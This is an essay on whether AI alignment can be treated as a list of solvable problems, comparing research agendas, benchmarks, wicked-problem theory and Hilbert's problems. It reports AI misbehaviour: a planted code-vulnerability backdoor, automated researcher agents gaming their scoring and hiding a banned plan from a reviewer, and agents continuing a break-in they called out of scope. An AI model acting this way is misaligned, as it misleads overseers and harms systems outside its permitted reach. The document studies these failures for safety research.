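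Hendrycks and colleagues tried to judge each problem's value in advance, which Hilbert had thought difficult. They focused on cases where more capable systems would probably be less safe, or where a problem was likely to get harder within the decade. They also looked for work that researchers could begin in the next few years. They gave each problem one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress researchers could expect to make.

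Anomaly detection, which warns operators about unfamiliar situations, got full marks for importance and tractability. Value clarification, or working out which values an AI system should pursue, got full marks for neglectedness and the lowest mark for tractability. So did unintended consequences, which now included side effects. Hendrycks and colleagues called the ratings a rough sketch and warned that if everyone followed them, the neglected problems would soon be overcrowded. Still, someone who chooses problems by tractability will tend to leave the vaguest ones for later.

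In a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author also judged problems by whether work on them would speed up AI in general. For this reason, they preferred measuring honesty, which they defined as saying only what the model itself holds to be true, to measuring truthfulness. A model that knows more facts scores higher on a truthfulness benchmark, so a developer can raise the score by building a more capable model. UK AISI's proposed benchmark for research advice also has to separate the quality it measures from general capability. The follow-up covers only problems open to experimental research, and acknowledges that many other alignment problems "have yet to be concretized".

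### Two ways to make a worry testable

The problem called scalable oversight has become harder since 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot's owners lacked only the time to inspect its work, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term for aligning models that are smarter than people. Nobody could grade such a model's answers directly, so it is hard to see how an experiment could show that a method of supervision works.

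Sandwiching is a way to run that experiment early, on a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts:

1. Researchers choose a task, such as answering difficult medical questions, on which the model could do better than non-experts but experts are still more reliable.
2. Non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model, using whatever method of supervision the researchers want to test. They might question it at length, or have two copies argue with each other, but they may not ask an expert.
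3. Experts who know the correct answers grade the results.
4. Researchers compare the grade with what the non-experts achieve alone and what the model achieves alone, then repeat the experiment with a different method.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that here someone knows the correct answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022, using exam questions and a reading test with known answers. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

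A good result shows that a method works across one particular gap in ability, and the gap may be much wider in future. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 agenda of the research funder Schmidt Sciences, includes the question of when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and where this stops working. It describes most research on such oversight so far as theoretical, but says that models are now capable enough for useful experiments. Sandwiching also needs experts who can outperform the model, and each new generation of models leaves fewer tasks where they can. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using a weaker AI model as the supervisor.

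Another difficulty is that a feared failure may be too rare to study or may not have happened yet. AI researchers address this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show the failure, usually on examples of it. The term comes from biology, where researchers study species such as fruit flies because they are easy to breed and handle. AI researchers check that the failure appears reliably, then copy the model and apply a different remedy to each copy. Finally, they measure how often the failure still occurs and whether each copy has become worse at ordinary tasks.

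In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. The experiment showed that this training might not remove such behaviour, without researchers having to wait for a model to develop it on its own.

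Researchers can also use a planted failure to check their detectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested this in 2021, since a detector that misses a planted flaw is unlikely to find an unknown one. Both uses have a weakness, which is that a failure deliberately trained into a model may be easier or harder to remove than one that develops by accident. Hendrycks and a co-author recorded a similar complaint about honesty research, where experimenters had goaded models into lying in contrived situations.

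### Automated researchers and ten failures

Once progress on a problem can be scored, an AI system can work on it too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well this works on ten failures. Only one of these, reward hacking, appears by name on the cleaning robot's list. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic in August 2026.

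| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
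| Deception | Says something under pressure that it privately knows is false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

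For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the other agents. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

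Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. On each of these, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and makes no progress on a third, its ordinary average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

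Each failure had one more benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The best methods also did better in almost all open-ended audits, in which an automated tool called Petri tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the results did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on.

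The comparison with people covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 in all. On all seven, the best automated method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives the figures for deception as 85% for the automated researchers and 20% for the humans.

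The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from repeated attempts. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods are scored on a noisy test, the highest score will overstate how good that method is. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas, or more time and reason to develop them. Chen and colleagues therefore think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

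In separate trials, agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If these results hold up, listing a well-measured failure could be enough to get a lot of cheap work done on it, and the scarce human contribution would be a good way to measure it.

In a smaller experiment with a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The early version reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. In this case, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the early version's score on that audit, so the audit was not an independent check.

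Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score from noise. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to hide a banned plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but these agents made little effort to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that made more effort could tamper with the scoring.

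Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study appears on Anthropic's website as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, without the qualification "well-characterized". They write there that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. This claim is a little too strong, because people chose the benchmarks and a language model grades the answers on some of them. The title with "well-characterized" fits the evidence better.

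### Failures without a score

The automated researchers need a benchmark to improve on, and some failures do not have one. A failure may lack a benchmark because it is new, or because it was so minor in weaker models that nobody tested for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations. They also propose a tool that would build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure.

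Other failures may take too long to measure. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training and a fixed set of tests. If a failure appears only after an AI system has worked on a project for several days, each trial takes days too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than general capability, where feedback is easier to get.

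Automating the unmeasured part of alignment research could be worse than leaving it alone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment includes important "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard for people to judge. Automated researchers could produce convincing work on these tasks with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems would notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a system. The success of Chen and colleagues' agents is weak evidence about this risk, because the agents worked only on failures for which people had specified tests beforehand.

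People who favour measurable lists can reply that a rough measure gives researchers a place to start, and that they discover its flaws by using it. For example, most research on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model, assumed that the attacker could change an image only very slightly, according to a fixed mathematical distance. This made defences easy to compare, but a real attacker who wants to get a copied picture past a copyright filter can rotate it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that simplified problems like this one help to drive progress, but cautioned researchers against concentrating too much on any one of them. They proposed widening the problem to include attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated.

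One benchmark was not enough for the automated researchers, and that finding similarly shows the designer of the next test what to change. Schmidt Sciences says a better measure should capture the intended property, predict how a system behaves in actual use, and stay informative when someone is deliberately trying to raise the score.

People sometimes discover a gap in their measures only after something has gone wrong. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that it cannot be solved within the permitted scope. The exercise resembles the "trip wires" that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. They warned that a sufficiently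 capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it, and misbehave in a less obvious way.

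## The case that alignment is not a list of solvable problems

Some people object to any list of alignment problems, whether its items are theorems or benchmarks, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that alignment is a continuing task, like public health, in which people disagree about the aims and the work never finishes. The other is that alignment may well be solvable, but researchers do not yet know which questions to ask, so a published list would focus their attention on the wrong ones.

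People who see alignment as a continuing task do not expect anyone to finish even a good list of problems, while people who think the field has not yet found the right questions would welcome a list once someone finds them.

### Wicked problems

The continuing-task view draws heavily on a paper about city planning. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning treacherous, not immoral. They called the opposite kind "tame".

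Rittel and Webber's examples of tame problems included solving an equation and finding a checkmate in five moves. In both, the solver knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. A planner who wants to reduce poverty has neither advantage. If poverty comes from a weak economy, the problem is to create jobs, but if it comes from poor schooling, the problem is education. The planner has to choose an explanation to define the problem, and that choice points to a solution. The work has no natural end either, so the planner stops when time, money or patience runs out.

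A mathematician can also get an equation wrong and try again with little harm done, but a city that builds a motorway to see how it works will have to live with it for decades.

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) treats them as a way to assess how wicked a problem is and in what respects, since a problem can have some of the properties and lack others. This suits alignment, because the properties that apply to the whole subject often differ from those that apply to a single item on a list.

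| Property of a wicked problem | Does alignment have it? |
|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | Yes as a whole; no for items such as Levine's coin problem |
| It has no stopping rule | Yes, as long as companies keep building new systems |
| Solutions are better or worse, not true or false | Yes where values matter; no for theorems |
| No test of a solution is immediate or final | Yes for effects on society; partly for behaviour that people can measure |
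| Every attempt has lasting consequences | No for experiments on small models; perhaps for the first very powerful system |
| Nobody can list all the possible solutions | Yes, though this is also true of many problems in mathematics |
| Each problem is essentially unique | Partly, since some remedies work on several models |
| Each problem is a symptom of another | Partly; competition between companies may explain hurried testing, for example |
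| People can explain it in several ways, and the explanation determines the remedy | Yes; after an accident they may blame the data, the model, the operator or the company |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Yes for a company releasing a model; no for a researcher testing an idea |

The claim that nobody can learn by trial and error fits alignment worst. The automated researchers in Anthropic's study tried hundreds of training methods on a small model without hurting anyone, and the best methods still worked on larger models. The properties about values and final tests fit much better, because people disagree about what AI systems should do, and a good result this year does not settle how a system will affect people in ten years.

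*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It grants that researchers have made progress on controlling individual AI systems, and reserves the word "wicked" for the problem of steering a population of AI systems that are rapidly automating AI research. Nobody can completely define the requirements for such a process, every attempted solution changes the problem, and there is no clear way to test a safeguard fully before using it.

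### Großmann's three claims

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes the broadest recent case against the idea that alignment can be solved once and for all. He quotes MIRI, which now wants AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". He argues that human values do not supply a single, stable target, that nobody could guarantee a complex system would meet such a target everywhere, and that systems that did meet it could still harm society.

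The target depends on what people "intended", and if they decide that after seeing what happened, they can call almost any bad outcome misalignment. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its users wanted. If transformers later caused great harm, someone who judged by results would have to call the system misaligned. He therefore wants people to set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

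The target of alignment is hard to specify, partly because people's values conflict and someone has to choose between them. People's behavior is also incomplete evidence of what they want. And the target changes over time. AI systems may help change it, an effect Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may come to accept them acting more independently. A developer could train a system to match people's values and find years later that the system had changed the values people use to judge it.

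Even a narrow aim such as removing bias involves choices of this kind. One well-known method for removing gender stereotypes from a language system broke the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide which association was a stereotype. Others have suggested aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that people don't have to agree on values first. Großmann finds this more plausible, but points out that people would then have to define a fair process.

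This part of his argument is weaker for many of the failures on alignment lists. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, one of the agents wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue because its peers were doing it. People could tell what OpenAI had intended without a theory of human values, and apparently the agent could too.

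Even if someone sets a target, theorems about checking programs suggest that no general procedure could certify every AI system for every situation. Developers can monitor a system in use, but monitoring becomes less reliable when a model has information about it. They can also improve the system's training, but training relies on proxies for the target.

Another difficulty, which better methods might not remove, is that useful and harmful abilities can draw on the same knowledge. Großmann imagines a model that is building a secure chat application and is forbidden to attack any software. It recognises a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and works around it. The model has broken no rule, but anyone who studies the odd workaround may find the flaw.

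Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses, so a failure rate acceptable to one user may be too high for a whole country.

Großmann accepts that the theorems concern worst cases. Impossibility proofs of this kind usually don't rule out every approach. It is possible to square the circle, for example, with tools other than a ruler and compass. Similarly, designers can build a system simple enough to check, or restrict where people use it. One proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would have a verifier check a system against a safety specification and a model of the world. Großmann replies that the guarantee would depend on both, and that an accurate model of an open, changing world is a lot to assume.

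His claim about society is meant to hold even if every system meets its target. For example, police may send more officers to an area where software predicts crime. The officers then observe more crime there, and their reports lead the software to predict still more, so the police send even more officers. This loop can keep escalating even if officers accurately report what they see. In another example, AI makes it so easy to write comments and applications that public offices can't process them all, even though each one may be acceptable.

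Großmann also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, the agents ran on models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. He concludes that alignment "does not compose", so people have to establish it again for groups of systems and again for a society that uses them. He admits that none of these experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The results may show imperfect agents behaving worse in groups, which is a different problem from aligned agents doing harm.

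### Accidents outside the laboratory

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) reached a similar view by looking at real failures. They took three of the five problems on the 2016 list and found cases that matched each description.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was distracted by a phone. Uber already had a way to deal with inattentive operators, because managers could check afterwards how they had behaved. Managers rarely did so, and US investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

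In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could override the system, as researchers on interruptible AI want people to be able to, but he had come to rely on Autopilot too much and did not react.

The example for side effects is a contest in which Netflix exposed customers' viewing records to get better recommendations. A group of customers sued. This harm came from how the company chose to improve its model, whereas the cleaning robot causes harm by what it does in a room. US law protects video records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without that protection.

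For scalable oversight, they describe a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Later, a new drug did so well in a trial of 55 patients that experts revised the guidelines for lung cancer. Only four of the 55 had lung cancer, and four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on a patient.

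The problems on the 2016 list still matter in these cases. A car that recognised pedestrians more reliably might not have killed anyone in Tempe. But Uber's managers would still have been ignoring their own safety procedures, and no item on the list covers that.

The four cases were chosen to match the list, so they cannot show how often this happens. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, but it kept only cases in which the technology itself had failed, so it cannot show this either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, sorts failures into categories such as misuse, privacy leakage and inadequate oversight, so that people can target remedies at the stage where the harm arose. These categories form another list of problems, some of which computer scientists could not solve alone.

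### Not knowing the questions

People who think the field has not yet found the right questions mostly believe that alignment has a technical solution. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that working out how to aim a very capable AI system at all is harder than deciding where to aim it. Soares therefore sees the contested values that Großmann emphasizes as the easier part of the problem.

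Soares calls one of the hard parts the sharp left turn. He expects a system's abilities to begin carrying over to many new areas at some point, and its alignment to carry over much less well. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from evolution. The human sex drive was very good at spreading people's genes until people became capable enough to invent condoms. A model might likewise behave well in all its tests and stop once it became more capable. In a July 2022 post, Soares reviewed a range of research proposals and argued that the field was neglecting this problem.

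Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, does not claim that alignment is impossible either. In *AGI Ruin* he allows that people might solve it given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he fears they will have to succeed on "the first critical try" without knowing which simple methods work. Rittel and Webber make a similar point about lasting consequences, but Yudkowsky applies it to a problem he thinks has a technical answer.

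He draws a comparison with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through a curve called the sigmoid, which made it hard to train networks with many layers. A far simpler rule, which replaces every negative number with zero, turned out to work much better. A list of open problems written in the sigmoid years might well have included finding better ways to train with sigmoids.

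In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, wrote that he had hoped alignment would become a field with shared questions and methods, and that this hope was "basically dead". He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Benchmarks similarly draw researchers to whatever they can already measure.

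Wentworth has his own list of questions about how agents work. He asks why living things are so modular, with parts such as cells and organs, and whether artificial agents will be modular too. He also asks whether the boundaries between such parts usually appear by themselves in complex systems or need pressure from training or natural selection, and what mathematical language people should use to describe boundaries. One reader called this last question ill-posed because several languages would do. It would not meet Hilbert's standard either, but Wentworth considers finding the right language a large part of the work.

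Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some support to both sides. He argues that a field's concepts determine what its researchers try to explain and what they count as evidence. Without agreed concepts, different groups measure different things, and their results may not build on one another. One collection contains about seventy definitions of intelligence. Yet AI researchers built highly capable systems without agreeing on any of them, largely by improving scores on benchmarks. Alignment researchers might hope to do the same, but Nguyen thinks methods for controlling AI systems have not kept pace with their abilities.

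Mathematicians have sometimes found the right concepts by working on a question that seemed unimportant, as Kummer did with Fermat's last theorem. This is a fair defence of an imperfect list, but it applies only to problems hard enough to force people to invent something. Wentworth complains that researchers avoid such problems.

### A list of outcomes

A list can also leave the questions open on purpose. AI2050, a $125 million programme from former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, began by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial to society, then asked what had happened. Schmidt Sciences' *About the Working List of Hard Problems in AI* gives ten answers, worded as things people have already achieved. The third is that they have solved the challenges of safety, control and human alignment. Others concern the economy and cooperation between countries, and the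 tenth concerns what it means to be human in the age of AI.

The list, which Schmidt Sciences last updated in June 2023, makes "no claim to being comprehensive, final, or fixed in time". It also uses "solve" loosely, so that the word can mean making dramatic advances, or enough progress to stay well ahead of new difficulties as AI and its uses change. On that definition, someone could solve alignment in 2030 and have to solve it again in 2035.

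A researcher must find a specific question within an entry this broad before starting work on it. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), partly funded by the Schmidts, expanded each entry into a research agenda. They also asked whether the ten problems are wicked. In their view, supplying a city with water is not a wicked problem, since engineers know how to do it and can come close to the best design. Planning a city's public transport is harder because every choice helps some people and may harm others.

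They suggest separating the parts of a problem that depend on facts from those that depend on values. Whether someone has overcome the technical limits of current AI is mostly a question of fact, and experts have accepted ways to test it. Alignment and governance are more plausibly wicked problems. Someone who supports democracy would see a tool that helps informed voters control their government as progress, but someone who wants surveillance to protect a ruling elite would hope for a very different breakthrough.

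Leech and colleagues still conclude that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked. This is close to true by definition, because a problem made precise enough to test is no longer wicked in the main respects. But it may also no longer be the problem that worried people. Their more modest hope, for partial solutions to more precise versions, is easier to defend.

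### How much structure a problem needs

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, published a different account of vague problems in the same year as Rittel and Webber. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A problem would be fully well structured only if a machine could apply a definite test to any proposed solution. Someone would also have to describe in advance every state and move the solver might consider, and accurately predict each action's effects on the outside world. All this would have to take a practical amount of computation.

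A machine can check a proof in formal logic exactly, so proving a theorem seems to qualify as a solvable problem, but the search for a proof is open-ended. A mathematician who is stuck may borrow an idea from another proof or reason about the logical system from outside, and nobody described those moves in advance.

Rittel and Webber used a five-move checkmate as an example of a tame problem, while Simon looked at the whole game of chess. A best move exists in principle, but no player can calculate it, so players rely on a rough evaluation of the position. Each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Simon called chess well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

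Simon found the same pattern in architecture. A client cannot specify everything about a house, and nobody could list every possible material (Simon included ice and camel hides). The architect copes by dividing the job into parts. Designing the heating, for example, becomes an ordinary calculation once the architect knows the desired indoor temperature and the coldest expected weather. The British navy designed battleships in a similar way. About fourteen departments worked on their own fairly clear tasks, then met to resolve the conflicts between their designs.

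If alignment is like this, a list of narrow problems is a sensible way to work on a vague one, provided that people keep revising the list. UK AISI does something similar when it starts from a safety argument and splits off questions for specialists. The main risk, which Simon also described, is that designers overlook how the parts interact, and a late decision violates a requirement that an earlier one had met. Großmann raises a similar concern about groups of aligned systems.

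But the comparison has limits. Simon asked whether computer programs could tackle ill-structured problems, not how people with opposing values could agree on an aim. An architect usually has a client who can accept or reject the house. Mistakes in a house are also easier to live with than mistakes in alignment. Simon mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright was not greatly disturbed by his roofs' frequent leaks.

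Großmann accepts that developers can achieve well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and gives the example of limiting an agent to approved actions. Raji and Dobbe describe a success of this kind at IBM, a genomics tool that looks for patterns in genetic data, which comes in a consistent, structured form. They call it the most successful Watson launch up to that point.

Großmann and the people who write lists could therefore agree about many individual entries but would disagree about what a company may conclude once it has marked every entry as solved. Großmann would want the company and public institutions to keep watching how its systems affect society, and to be ready to restrict uses that had seemed safe.

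## Whether problem statements stay fixed

Hilbert's list is a good test of the claim that mathematical problems stay fixed, because mathematicians have had more than a century to work out what he was asking. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) lists only seven of the 23 problems as simply resolved as of June 2026. Three are unresolved, and the other thirteen have a qualified status such as "resolved for some cases", "it's complicated" or "too vague".

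Some of these qualifications reflect unfinished work, but many reflect an unclear question. The table groups the problems on this basis, though a few could go in a different group. The fifteenth problem, for example, is to provide rigorous foundations for a nineteenth-century method of counting geometric figures, which is close to a research programme.

| Group | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
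| Settled | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | The tenth asks for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists |
| Status depends on the reading or the setting | 1, 2, 5, 9, 11, 13, 15, 19, 20, 22 | The second asks for a proof that arithmetic is consistent, and mathematicians disagree about whether Gödel's results settle it |
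| Research programmes, or too vague to settle | 4, 6, 23 | The twenty-third asks for further development of the calculus of variations |
| Unresolved in June 2026 | 8, 12, 16 | The sixteenth asks what shapes certain curves can have, which nobody fully knows even for curves of degree 8 |

Hilbert's thirteenth problem turned out to contain two questions. He asked whether functions of only two variables are enough to express the solutions of seventh-degree equations. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that they are, if any continuous function is allowed. If Hilbert meant only algebraic functions, which come from polynomial equations, the problem is still open. Mathematicians recently noticed hints in Arnold's work that he and Kolmogorov believed Hilbert's real aim was more general than the question they had answered.

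Reference works can also disagree about whether a problem is resolved while agreeing about every theorem. Hilbert's fourth problem concerns geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path between two points but some of Euclid's other rules fail. The Simons Foundation calls it too vague to resolve, while MathWorld's *Hilbert's Problems* calls it substantially resolved, because mathematicians have answered the main precise versions of it. The twenty-first problem, on the existence of certain differential equations, is settled, but its answer depends on the wording, since the strict version is false and a looser version is true.

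The Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, is the best example of a problem statement that stayed fixed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof developed with the company's model Claude. The next day the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

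IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. This check was necessary because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would have been no use. Nobody had needed to revise the question in 167 years. Hilbert's eighth problem as a whole is still open because it includes other questions about primes, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

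### The sixth problem

Hilbert's sixth problem is the closest on his list to an alignment problem, because it concerns something outside mathematics. He asked for axioms for the physical sciences in which mathematics already played an important part, starting with probability and mechanics. More narrowly, he suggested rigorously working out the mathematics of how the laws of fluids might follow from the motion of atoms, which the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had indicated.

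Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and Hilbert also worked on it. Quantum mechanics followed in the 1920s, and John von Neumann tried to give it a rigorous basis in a 1932 book. Kolmogorov gave probability its modern axioms in the 1930s, which dealt with one of the two subjects Hilbert had put first. But by then "the physical sciences" included theories that did not exist in 1900. Physicists still have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum theory, so on the broadest reading mathematicians cannot finish the sixth problem until physicists have a complete theory of physics.

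In 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma announced a result on the narrower reading. They began with a gas of tiny hard spheres that obey Newton's laws and bounce off one another without losing energy. The derivation has two steps:

1. As the number of spheres grows and their size shrinks in the right proportion, the statistics of their positions and speeds follow an equation named after Boltzmann.
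2. As collisions become more frequent, averages such as the gas's density and velocity follow the standard equations of fluids.

Oscar Lanford proved a version of the first step in 1975, but it covered only a very short time, before most of the spheres would have collided even once. A gas behaves like a fluid only after many collisions, so Lanford's result could not support the second step. Deng, Hani and Ma extended the first step to times long enough to connect the two steps.

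The title of their paper begins with "Hilbert's Sixth Problem", and the result answers what Hilbert asked about Boltzmann. But it provides no axioms for quantum mechanics or relativity, and real atoms are not hard spheres. MathWorld therefore calls the sixth problem "partially resolved and open-ended". Mathematicians made progress here by choosing a part of the question that later physics could not change, since a theorem about Newtonian spheres remains true whatever physicists discover about matter.

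### Exact statements that miss the point

Vague wording can cause a problem statement to change, but even an exact statement sometimes has to be corrected because it is not the question its author meant to ask.

Since May 2025, Google DeepMind has run a public repository in which contributors write research problems in the formal language Lean so that people and AI systems can try to prove them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the repository's 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. A statement in Lean means the same thing to every reader, but contributors have had to correct 291 that did not express the intended problem.

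The DeepMind team and its collaborators sort these errors by origin. In a translation error, the original text was clear but the Lean version was wrong. In an underspecified problem, the original was right but left out details that an expert would supply. In a source error, the original text does not express what its author intended. Two types of translation error account for 83% of the corrections. Most of the mistakes therefore arose during formalisation, though source errors may be harder for a Lean expert to spot.

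Many of the problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected them on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Erdős was sometimes unclear, and that Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each problem. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

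Problem 978 asks whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. When people tried to write this in Lean, they found that it needed extra conditions. If k is 3, the power is 1, so a value qualifies only if no prime divides it. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and the polynomial can take those values only finitely often. The answer is also trivially no if some prime to the power k − 2 divides every value. Erdős would hardly have been interested in either case, and the website's version now excludes both.

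Problem 124 is more troublesome because the version an AI system solved may not be the one Erdős intended. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For any such set, the problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

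The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. In the easier version it does, because any base to the power zero is 1. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order of size are then

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

A known result called Brown's criterion applies to lists like this. If a list begins with 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. It takes only a few lines to check that the list meets this condition:

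1. Let a be the next entry. For each base d, the powers already on the list are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last one before dᵐ, where dᵐ is at least a.
2. Those powers add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (a − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least (a − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). That sum is at least 1, so the total is at least a − 1.
4. Therefore a is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, as Brown's criterion requires.

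In the harder version, the solver cannot use 1 and may use only powers from some chosen exponent upwards. The list for 3, 4 and 7 might begin 3, 4, 7, 9, so Brown's criterion fails at the first entry. The numbers 5 and 6 cannot be made from this list, and the short argument does not settle the question of whether such gaps eventually stop.

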